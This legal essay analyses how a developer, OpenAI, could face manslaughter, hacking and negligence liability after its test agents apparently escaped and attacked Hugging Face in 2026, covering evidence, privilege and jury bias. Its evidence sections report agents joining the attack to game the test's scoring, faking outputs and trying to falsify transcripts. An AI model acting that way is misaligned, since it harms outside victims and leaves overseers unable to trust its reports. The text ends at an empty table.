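Suppose agents escaped from a developer's test and disabled a hospital's computers, and a patient died because doctors couldn't see her records. In California, a prosecutor could charge involuntary manslaughter without showing that anyone meant the agents to enter the hospital's computers. The crime would be the developer's own carelessness in running the test, so it wouldn't matter whether the law regarded the agents as tools, employees or something else.

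For carelessness to support a manslaughter charge, it must amount to criminal negligence. California's jury instruction defines this as reckless conduct that creates a high risk of death or great bodily injury, when a reasonable person would have known of that risk. The standard is objective, so in *Walker v. Superior Court* (1988), a mother who relied on prayer instead of medical treatment for her daughter's meningitis could not avoid trial by pointing to her sincere belief that it would work. A director who honestly thought a test was safe could likewise face trial if that belief was grossly unreasonable. In this respect, manslaughter is easier to prove than crimes that require the defendant to have been aware of the risk.

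The most prominent example of a company admitting involuntary manslaughter is Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility. On 8 November 2018 a worn metal hook broke on a transmission line that was almost a century old. The falling cable started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Prosecutors accused PG&E of neglecting the line despite knowing that such equipment wore out and could start fires. In June 2020 the company, through its chief executive, Bill Johnson, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire.

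PG&E paid a fine of about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed, and nobody went to prison. The district attorney said there was not enough evidence to charge any individual. Many people had been responsible for the line over the decades, so it was easier to blame the company for neglecting it than to blame any one person.

A developer that knew of a way out of its test environment and didn't fix it would be in a similar position to PG&E. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about before restarting its tests in July, which would help its defence even if the fix was too narrow. A fatal accident is also much easier to foresee from a power line in dry forest than from a test in which agents try to cheat. A death would be easier to foresee if the developer had been warned that agents had entered a hospital's systems or the controls of a water plant. PG&E's guilty plea also sets no precedent, because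 no court had to decide how the law applied to the company.

Proving causation would be a serious obstacle. In September 2020 a 78-year-old woman died after hackers disabled computers at University Hospital Düsseldorf in Germany and her ambulance had to take her to another city. Prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but dropped that part of the case because they could not show that the delay had killed her. She was already so ill that she might have died anyway.

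### Florida's criminal investigation

OpenAI has already faced a criminal investigation by Florida's Attorney General, over its chatbot rather than its agents. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the investigation, which is separate from the civil lawsuit Florida filed on 1 June. The paper connects both to allegations that a chatbot gave people information or guidance before a suicide, a mass shooting at a university and a double murder.

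To convict OpenAI of helping with a shooting, Florida would ordinarily have to prove that somebody at the company intended to help the gunman. Manslaughter by culpable negligence does not require that intent, but prosecutors would have to prove gross and flagrant disregard for human life. Against either charge, the defence would stress that the gunman chose to kill. Prosecutors would not face that argument if AI agents caused a death by attacking someone during a test, because the developer itself would have set the agents running.

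Rinkerman thinks it is too early to tell whether Florida is leading a trend or will remain an outlier. Florida's investigation does not appear to have produced charges against OpenAI so far, and opening an investigation requires much less evidence than securing a conviction.

### English criminal law

The Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main hacking law in the United Kingdom, leads to much the same result as the CFAA. Under section 1, a person commits a crime by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so a criminal who sends out an agent to hack whomever it can could not defend himself by saying that he had not chosen the victim. This rule doesn't help prosecutors against a developer that meant its agents to attack only systems it had permission to use.

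Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, and section 3ZA covers those who are reckless about causing serious damage to human welfare, the economy or national security. The maximum sentence under section 3ZA is life imprisonment in the gravest cases. As in America, the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised. The English definition of an act includes causing an act to be done, so an English court would have less trouble linking the company to what its agents did.

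A developer faces more risk under English law when it releases a model. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for computer crime. A company that sells a general coding agent to millions of people knows that a few of them are criminals, but it would argue that any particular copy is unlikely to be used for crime. That argument would be much weaker if people chose the model mainly because it would hack on request.

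Convicting a company is traditionally harder in England. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a shop manager's fault was not the supermarket's own, because he was not part of the company's "directing mind and will". Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes in 2023, so a senior manager's guilt can now count as the company's. A bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending the change to every crime. On-call staff like those who let OpenAI's run continue on 27 June would probably be too junior to make the company liable under either rule.

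If someone died, prosecutors could use the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. It applies if the way an organisation managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Jurors can consider the failings of the whole organisation without finding one guilty manager, which would help prosecutors if a developer's warnings were scattered among several teams. Only the organisation can be guilty of this offence, and the main punishment is an unlimited fine.

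Individuals can be charged with gross negligence manslaughter, but English courts protect people who lacked the crucial information. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly and missed signs of a condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction, holding that the risk of death must have been serious and obvious to a reasonable person who knew what she knew at the time, not what a proper examination would have revealed. A safety manager who carelessly failed to read a log could make the same argument, even if the log recorded agents entering a hospital's network.

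The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. It warned of "liability gaps" in which no person or company is responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and said that crimes requiring knowledge or intention were one source of difficulty. It made no firm proposals, but raised the radical possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that they could be liable themselves. That would do little to punish a test-time attack, because a court can't imprison software and an agent could pay a fine only with money somebody had given it. A developer might even welcome the change, since it could then try to shift blame to the AI system.

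## What evidence would show what the developer knew?

Recklessness, punitive damages and most criminal charges depend on what particular people knew and when, and little evidence of that is public. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report, points out that OpenAI quoted almost none of its agents' reasoning and none of its employees'. OpenAI disclosed that on-call staff saw no need to stop the run on 27 June 2026, but not why. Any messages those staff sent each other that day could be more useful to a plaintiff than anything the company has published since.

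### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | How the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model could attack outsiders, or tended to | The test conditions were different, or nobody had analysed the results yet |
| Monitoring alerts | When a warning reached the company | Staff received many false alarms, or the alert described something less serious |
| Agent logs | What the agents did, and what a reader would have learned | Nobody had read them |
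| Incident tickets | Who investigated, and what they concluded | The responders fixed the problem as they understood it |
| Staff messages | What individuals believed at the time | The writer was guessing, joking or too junior to matter |
| Risk reviews | The company had identified the danger | It had also taken reasonable precautions |
| Board papers | Senior people received a warning | The warning was vague, or one of dozens |
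| Public safety documents | The company thought a precaution necessary and practical | The document described products, not research |
| Testimony from employees and whistleblowers | What people said in meetings, and why they made a decision | The witness has a grievance, or is judging with hindsight |

A plaintiff usually needs several of these records to connect a warning to a decision. In OpenAI's case, the alert of 27 June proves that a warning arrived, and the incident ticket should show how the responders interpreted it. To prove that the restart on 7 July was reckless, the plaintiff would also need evidence that whoever approved the restart had seen or heard about the ticket.

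Press reports can help a plaintiff decide what to look for, but they are poor evidence. Unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI's tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. A court would normally need to hear that from the employees themselves. Their testimony could help either side, since it would explain how honest staff missed the signs but also suggest the company was running more tests than it could supervise.

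### Preservation demands and subpoenas

In a letter of 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including those on how it discovered the attack, earlier intrusions by its agents, and any concerns about its testing. They warned that courts could penalise the company for losing relevant material. They also told it not to punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing complex attacks until it could show that the testing was safe.

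OpenAI did not have to stop its tests, because the letter was not a court order. But the letter made it hard for the company to argue that it had not expected litigation. A California appeal court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is probable or likely. OpenAI's duty arguably began on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in.

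If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can also tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. OpenAI's first warnings appeared in May, but a routine deletion that month, before anyone expected a lawsuit, would normally bring no penalty. Security repairs can also destroy evidence. OpenAI kept the storage of the software library it shut down on 5 July, but later wiped and reinstalled some compromised machines, which was sensible provided somebody had copied the evidence first.

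Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that six of its 16 requests repeat the letter almost word for word. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) also orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model testing. If OpenAI withholds a document as legally privileged, it must list the date, author, recipients and grounds. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when and why. If the list of privileged documents showed that a manager asked a lawyer about escaped agents on 28 June, that would suggest the manager knew of the danger, even if the advice stayed secret.

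Employees who raised concerns may be the best witnesses because they can tell investigators which documents to ask for, but they may fear exposure. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but not necessarily those who give company secrets to a private auditor.

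The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, California has seen what OpenAI told outsiders but not what its employees told each other, which matters far more for proving what the company knew. OpenAI may reply that the state asked for too much. Alabama, for example, demanded all documents relating to the tests behind the July attack, and a judge might well narrow a request that broad.

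### Discovery in a lawsuit

A private plaintiff has to sue before it can compel a developer to produce evidence. It can then use discovery, in which each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. In California, it can require a company to send its most qualified witness on a chosen topic, such as what the company knew about escapes before 7 July. Beyond their own knowledge, that witness must give information reasonably available to the company, which helps when several teams each knew a little.

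Plaintiffs usually can't begin by deposing the chief executive. In *Liberty Mutual v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeal court held that they must first try less intrusive discovery methods unless the executive has unique or superior personal knowledge.

Third parties may also hold useful records. OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 of them by 30 September, according to Duball. Their logs could show when an intrusion happened, independently of OpenAI, but not when OpenAI learned of it.

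A developer has good reasons to keep some records private, since agent logs can contain working attack methods and trade secrets. A judge can issue a protective order, which might let only the other side's lawyers and experts read the logs, on a computer with no internet connection. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked and what agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publication would help victims who can't afford a lawsuit, but it would also help criminals unless the records were carefully edited.

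### Privilege over incident reports

Companies often have their lawyers hire the experts who investigate a security breach, partly hoping to keep the findings confidential. American law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, as well as material prepared because of expected litigation. OpenAI says outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were hired to assist its lawyers, so OpenAI may try to withhold their work.

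*In re Capital One* (2020) shows how a company can lose a claim that its investigation report is protected from disclosure. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million people, the bank's lawyers hired Mandiant, a security company that already had a contract with the bank for similar work. Capital One shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even if it had not expected lawsuits.

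Other companies have had more success protecting investigations from disclosure by separating the legal and business work. In 2015 a court largely protected an investigation done for the retailer Target's lawyers, because a separate team had examined the same breach for ordinary business purposes. OpenAI's position looks more like Capital One's, because OpenAI needed to understand the July attack to repair its systems. Whether a court would protect OpenAI's investigation would depend on what its lawyers asked the experts to do and who received the results.

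Attorney-client privilege would not protect the underlying facts. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that a company can protect what its employees told its lawyers, but an employee must still answer questions about what happened. The alerts and staff messages of May and June are unlikely to be privileged, since people mostly wrote them to do their jobs, not to get legal advice.

English courts let a party withhold a document prepared for litigation only if litigation was its dominant purpose. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow sought the railway's internal report on the collision that had killed her husband. The House of Lords ordered the railway to disclose it, because preventing further accidents had been at least as important a purpose as preparing for her claim.

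### What the jury would see

A jury may never see a document that a plaintiff obtains in discovery. The Federal Rules of Evidence would apply to a prosecution or lawsuit in federal court. The California lawsuits of 2026 are in state court, where the state's similar Evidence Code applies. A judge will probably decide those cases without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that there is no right to one under the Unfair Competition Law. A negligence claim for damages would normally go to a jury.

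Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker, but a party can't use this rule to keep out its own statements. OpenAI's admission that earlier signals could have triggered an earlier response would therefore be admissible against it. Messages from its on-call staff are harder to use. Federal courts admit an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job. California's courts usually require the employee to have had authority to speak for the company, which tends to mean someone senior.

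A plaintiff can often avoid the hearsay rule by offering a message as proof of a warning rather than proof of the facts in it. Suppose a researcher messaged the director on 6 July that agents would get out again within days. The message is admissible to show that the director received a warning, whether or not the researcher was right. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) notes that a statement offered to prove a person's state of mind is relevant only if that person heard it. Records showing whether the director opened the message can therefore matter as much as its contents.

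Earlier incidents are admissible if they are similar enough to the one in dispute. Courts require less similarity if the plaintiff is trying to prove notice, because the earlier incident only needs to have been enough to alert the defendant to the danger. The escapes in May would probably qualify even though those agents were doing different tasks. An intrusion that OpenAI discovered only in August is not evidence that the company had notice in July, but it might help to show that the agents were dangerous.

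Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407 and section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use later safety improvements to prove negligence. Without this rule, companies might delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. The plaintiff can use the improvements for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. If OpenAI conceded that its new monitoring was possible in July, the plaintiff couldn't use the monitoring to prove feasibility.

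That concession would not protect OpenAI much. The company already used filters and standing instructions in its commercial products before the attack, so they are not later improvements. Its finding that another model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions may also be admissible. The First Circuit, for example, held in *Prentiss & Carlisle* (1992) that Rule 407 does not cover an analysis done after an accident.

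### The agents' recorded reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and the developer can store it. In July, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "malicious activity" and decided not to take part, according to Wijk and colleagues. That does not prove that any human knew about the attack, because it may have been weeks before anyone at OpenAI read the sentence.

The text still helps to establish what happened and which agents were responsible. It can support constructive notice, because jurors can see what a reasonable developer would have learned by reading it. It is also evidence that monitoring could have worked, because it contained warning signs that an alarm could detect. If records show that an employee read that sentence during the attack, it becomes evidence of what that employee knew at the time.

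A developer probably couldn't exclude the reasoning as hearsay. The hearsay rule applies to statements by people, and the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014) that images and data from an automatic traffic camera were not hearsay. An AI model's reasoning resembles human testimony much more than a photograph does, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the rule is probably a poor fit for AI output because nobody can cross-examine a machine. A judge could still exclude passages that would unfairly prejudice or confuse jurors. Some of the July reasoning contains exclamations such as "OH MY GOD!", which might lead jurors to treat the agents as human conspirators.

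The plaintiff must also authenticate the transcripts, which means offering enough evidence for a jury to find that they are what the plaintiff says they are. This would be easy if OpenAI produced them from its own records. Some agents tried to falsify the transcripts, which is a more serious concern. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had deliberately faked outputs in more than 7 percent of the transcripts they studied. All the examples they saw were easy to spot, and they found no agent that had succeeded in changing the original source of the transcripts. An expert could explain this to jurors, who might trust the transcripts in general while doubting particular entries.

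An authentic transcript may not reveal why the model acted. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report*, however, describes tests in which a model had to reason in writing to use a hint, and the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. A long, complicated attack probably requires such reasoning, so its transcripts should be more informative than the explanation of a simple answer.

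Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. A court can reasonably use this as evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but it should be more cautious about treating a single sentence from a model as proof of that model's motive. Such a sentence would prove nothing about a human's intent.

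### AI analysis and proposed Rule 707

No legal team could read millions of transcripts, so both sides would probably use AI to search and summarise them, which can introduce errors. In one transcript from July, an agent gave an innocuous description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's code. An AI system that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

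Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers AI-generated evidence without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. It would cover an AI system's finding that 300 transcripts showed an intention to attack outsiders. It probably would not cover the transcripts themselves when a party offers them as a record of what the agents did.

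The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft in May 2026. The party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side and show that the evidence was reliable, ordinarily by calling an expert. If nobody could explain how the AI reached its result, tests showing a low error rate might be enough. A plaintiff could prepare by having people check a random sample of the AI's findings.

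The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee decided to consult technical experts before releasing the revised draft for public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. By early November officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth's argument that courts can already admit AI evidence without a human expert. If she is right, abandoning the rule would leave them able to do so.

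### Experts and reruns

An expert could explain to jurors what an alert meant or what a competent developer would have done about it, but can't testify to what a director was thinking. In federal court, the judge first decides whether the expert's methods are reliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested considering whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. These factors are hard to apply to AI safety, where methods can be only months old, but judges can use them flexibly.

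California courts require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted, rather than following *Daubert*. Under *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012), judges must also exclude speculative expert opinions.

Either side might want to rerun the attack in a sealed copy of the original environment. OpenAI stopped running the main model on 25 July and moved its saved versions to restricted storage. Wijk and colleagues could not run it. A court could order OpenAI to allow a supervised test, but somebody would first have to rebuild the environment and imitate Hugging Face's systems, including flaws that Hugging Face may since have fixed. Courts generally require the conditions of an experiment to be substantially similar to those of the accident.

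A rerun could also mislead because AI models don't behave the same way every time. If one agent in 1,000 starts an attack, 50 reruns would have about a 95 percent chance of producing no attacks, while a test with 20,000 agents should produce about 20. Running agents separately would miss the effect of the messages they exchanged in July. Even a rerun that reproduced the attack would show only what the model could do. That result would help prove notice if a reasonable developer would have run the same experiment before the attack.

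### Writing down the decision to remove a safeguard

Lawyers often advise companies to document risky decisions, and a developer has good reason to do so whenever it switches off a safeguard for a test. A useful record would include why the test required the change, what other protection remained, who approved the change and when they would review it. If an agent later escaped, a director without such a record would have to rely on memory, which jurors might distrust.

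The record could help either side, depending on the reasons it gives, as could a written decision to carry on after an escape. The hearsay rule favours the plaintiff, who can use the company's own statement against it. The company may need an exception, such as the one for routine business records, to use the document in its defence. It could also show why the director believed the environment was sealed by offering an engineer's assurance that it was, even if the assurance was wrong.

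Sending every such decision through a lawyer would not solve the problem. The developer might be able to keep a genuine request for legal advice confidential, but it generally can't rely on part of that advice in court while hiding the rest. A developer that expects to defend its reasons is better off recording them in an ordinary engineering document before the test begins. If the person writing the document can't give a good reason for removing the safeguard, the developer should leave it on.

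## How would a lay jury judge the case?

Even a well-kept record of a developer's decisions helps only if the people judging the case can understand it, and they may be jurors with no technical training. However, a judge will probably decide the lawsuits that nonprofits and California's Attorney General have filed.

### Who gets a jury?

California's constitution guarantees a jury in the kinds of civil cases that had one in 1850. These include claims for compensation, but not requests for an injunction, which belonged to a separate branch of law called equity.

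Four district attorneys sued a company under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which allows an injunction and penalties in the same case. The company argued that the penalties entitled it to a jury. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2020) disagreed in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court*. She reasoned that legislators had worded the UCL broadly so that judges could apply it flexibly, drawing on their experience of similar business practices. She limited the ruling to the UCL and the state's false advertising law.

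Judges usually decide public nuisance claims without a jury too, if the state wants only an order to end the nuisance. In *ConAgra*, the lead paint case, the companies argued that the $1.15 billion clean-up fund they had to pay into was really compensation. The appeal court replied that the fund would pay only for future work and that the companies would get back anything left after four years. By that reasoning, a judge alone could make OpenAI pay for safer testing, but not for Hugging Face's past losses.

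A hacked company that sued for compensation could have a jury trial, and so could a developer or director accused of a serious crime. In California, nine of the twelve jurors must agree in a civil trial, and all twelve must agree to convict in a criminal one. If a plaintiff wants both compensation and an injunction, the judge may rule on the injunction first, and the judge's findings can bind the jury.

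Under California's standard jury instruction on reasonable care, number 401, a person is negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. Jurors get no list of safeguards, and they must judge OpenAI's restart of 7 July 2026 on what the company knew, or should have known, that day.

### Judging a decision after the accident

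Jurors find that last task hard, because they know about the accident before they hear about the decisions that led to it. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter, when raising it might prevent a flood. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood, and the other as a trial after ice and a drifting barge had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. Both groups had to apply a threshold based on Hand's formula, under which a flood had to be likely enough to justify the operator's cost.

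According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24 percent of the students at the hearing wanted to hire an operator, but 56.9 percent of those at the trial thought the city should have hired one. In a third group, which also heard the trial, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to imagine other outcomes. These instructions made no significant difference.

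The experiment was small, but others had similar results. The Jury Expert, a trial magazine, describes a 1999 study by Hastie and colleagues in which participants judged a railway that wanted to keep running despite an order to stop. When they were told of no accident, 33 percent said it should not run. When they were told that a train had crashed and spilled toxins, 67 percent condemned the decision to run it.

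The effect could decide a case against a developer. In the earlier example, a $2 million pause in testing becomes worth its cost when the chance of a break-in reaches 4 percent. A careful engineer might have estimated the chance at 2 percent and continued testing. Jurors who know that the break-in happened may think the engineer should have estimated 20 percent, and find the same decision negligent.

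Judges are also prone to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises research in which judges who knew about the harm found it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. Having a judge decide the UCL claims would therefore not protect OpenAI from hindsight bias.

### Punishing the calculation

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave car accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They were more likely to award punitive damages if the manufacturer had systematically compared the cost of a safety improvement with the risk. Awards also tended to rise with the value the company had placed on a life, apparently because people used that figure as a starting point. Weighing the danger carefully before a test may therefore not protect a developer from an angry jury, even if the calculation counts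 outsiders' losses in full.

Viscusi cites a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to the passengers of a Chevrolet Malibu. The company had analysed the cost of fires and of design changes. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

Jurors may have a better reason for their reaction than Viscusi allows. If a company calculated the danger to strangers and accepted it, the company was aware of the risk, and awareness is part of what the law punishes. But jurors go too far if they punish a sound calculation more than a failure to make one, because that rewards developers for not thinking about outsiders at all. In later experiments, Viscusi (2002) found that the size of awards depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial. Model jury instructions did not solve the problem because mock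 jurors were unwilling or unable to follow them.

### Telling recklessness from knowledge

Criminal cases and some hacking claims depend on fine distinctions between states of mind. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen et al., 2011) gave people short stories about someone who caused harm and varied what that person was thinking. Participants could usually tell purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct apart, even without the Model Penal Code's definitions, but they could not reliably separate knowledge from recklessness. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther et al., 2014) found that the wording affected how well participants did.

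Mistaking recklessness for knowledge matters most when a charge or claim requires knowledge, such as one under California's hacking law. Jurors might hear that a director thought another escape quite likely, decide that he "knew", and find against him although he was only reckless. The mistake matters less for punitive damages in California, where conscious disregard of a probable danger can be enough.

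### Blame when a machine is involved

Experiments suggest that how much lay people blame a machine depends on whether a human also made a mistake. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in cars that a human and a computer controlled together. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one. If both had, they blamed the machine less. A developer could benefit from this tendency if a careless user contributed to an attack.

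People may judge a human more harshly for ignoring a machine's warning. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked lay people about a radiologist who had missed a problem on a scan. Participants were more likely to find the radiologist at fault if an AI tool had detected the problem than if the tool had missed it too. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's run continue on 27 June had also received an automated alert, though it did not show that an outsider was in danger.

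### Do mock juries predict real ones?

Most of these studies are much simpler than a trial. Participants read or hear a summary, face no real defendant and often answer alone. Bornstein (1999) reviewed two decades of jury simulations and found that results usually differed little between students and other adults, or between people who read the case and people who watched it. This is somewhat reassuring about studies like Kamin and Rachlinski's, but the review compared simulations with each other rather than with real trials.

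Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) organised about 500 mock juries for *Deliberating about Dollars* and found that groups tended to award more than their typical member had favoured beforehand. Group discussion therefore does not necessarily moderate individual reactions.

Real verdicts are difficult to use as a check on the hindsight experiments. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* notes that court archives record few details of the evidence and that commercial verdict reports overrepresent cases with large awards. Eisenberg and colleagues (2002) compared real trials before judges and juries and found little difference in how often each awarded punitive damages or in how those awards related to compensation. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert rejects using hindsight experiments to argue for changing the jury's role. The experiments are good evidence of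 which way jurors are likely to err, but they can't predict how often a developer would lose.

### The two Ford Pinto trials

Two juries considered the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and reached opposite results. In *Grimshaw*, a California civil case brought by a badly burned boy, jurors saw Ford's crash tests. They also heard Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testify that senior managers had approved the car knowing that its tank could rupture at low speeds. In 1978, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages.

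Indiana prosecuted Ford after three teenagers died in August 1978, when a van hit their 1973 Pinto. Ford faced three counts of reckless homicide and a maximum fine of $30,000. The judge excluded many of Ford's internal documents, including material about earlier models. Because the law had changed that summer, jurors had to consider whether Ford had recklessly failed to repair the car or warn its owners during the 41 days before the crash. Ford had announced a recall in June, and it argued that the van was going so fast that any similar car would have leaked fuel. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980 after deliberating for four days.

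| | *Grimshaw*, California | Indiana prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Was the design defective, and did Ford consciously disregard safety? | Did Ford recklessly fail to repair the car or warn its owners? |
| Period that mattered | The design and sale of the car | 41 days in the summer of 1978 |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not, including for punitive damages at that time | Beyond reasonable doubt |
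| Internal evidence | Crash tests and a former executive's testimony | Much less, after the judge's rulings |
| Result | $125 million in punitive damages, later reduced | Acquittal |

The verdicts are compatible, since the juries answered different questions on different evidence. A developer could likewise lose a civil claim and be acquitted of a crime over the same test. The ruling on earlier models also matters for AI, because developers replace their models far more often than Ford replaced the Pinto. A developer would try to exclude test results from an older model, and the plaintiff would have to show that the newer one shared the dangerous tendency.

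Public memory of the Pinto is a poor guide to either trial. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found Viscusi's results unsurprising after the outcry over reports that Ford had rejected an $11 safety change because of a cost-benefit analysis. Gary Schwartz (1991), in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, noted that Ford wrote the analysis for federal regulators. It concerned fuel leaks in rollovers and covered American cars and light trucks generally. Prospective jurors who have read that an AI company "knew" its agents would attack may be just as mistaken about what is in the company's documents.

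### Benavides v. Tesla

In a more recent trial, jurors judged a partly autonomous system that had harmed strangers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

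The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and should have done more to keep them attentive. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, including one on that drive. Each strikeout disabled Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer suspension would have prevented the crash.

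Tesla mainly argued that it had warned McGee. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said he had ignored the car's alerts and never read its manual. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Its lawyer told jurors that McGee had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing, and concluded, "The cause is that he dropped his cellphone." McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much", according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). The plaintiffs said the name "Autopilot" and statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged that trust.

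On 1 August 2025, after about seven hours of deliberation, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury valued the family's loss at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Jurors evidently could blame both a reckless user and a company. The division of fault also fits Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the human more, although one verdict proves little. In a test-time attack, there would be no reckless user to take two-thirds of the blame, as McGee did.

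The punitive award is harder to interpret. Jurors heard that Tesla had failed to produce data from the crash until a forensic expert recovered it. Tesla said this was an honest mistake, and by its account the judge found no bad faith. She ruled that the data dispute could not justify punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it suggested a guilty conscience about the defects. Tesla thinks this inflamed the jury, and notes that Angulo received $16 million more than his lawyers requested. A developer that is slow to hand over its agents' logs runs a similar risk, even if it has an innocent explanation.

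Jurors also heard about earlier Autopilot crashes. The judge told them to use the crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect had caused them. A jury hearing about earlier escapes by OpenAI's systems might receive a similar instruction, but it is hard to hear about several accidents without drawing conclusions about their cause.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek reports that several states have backed the company, arguing that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. In July, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the verdict punishes Tesla for a pioneering safety feature.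 The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

### One timeline, two stories

If a victim's claim for compensation over OpenAI's July attack reached a jury, both sides could accept the dates in OpenAI's report and still tell very different stories.

| 2026 | The victim's lawyer | OpenAI's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
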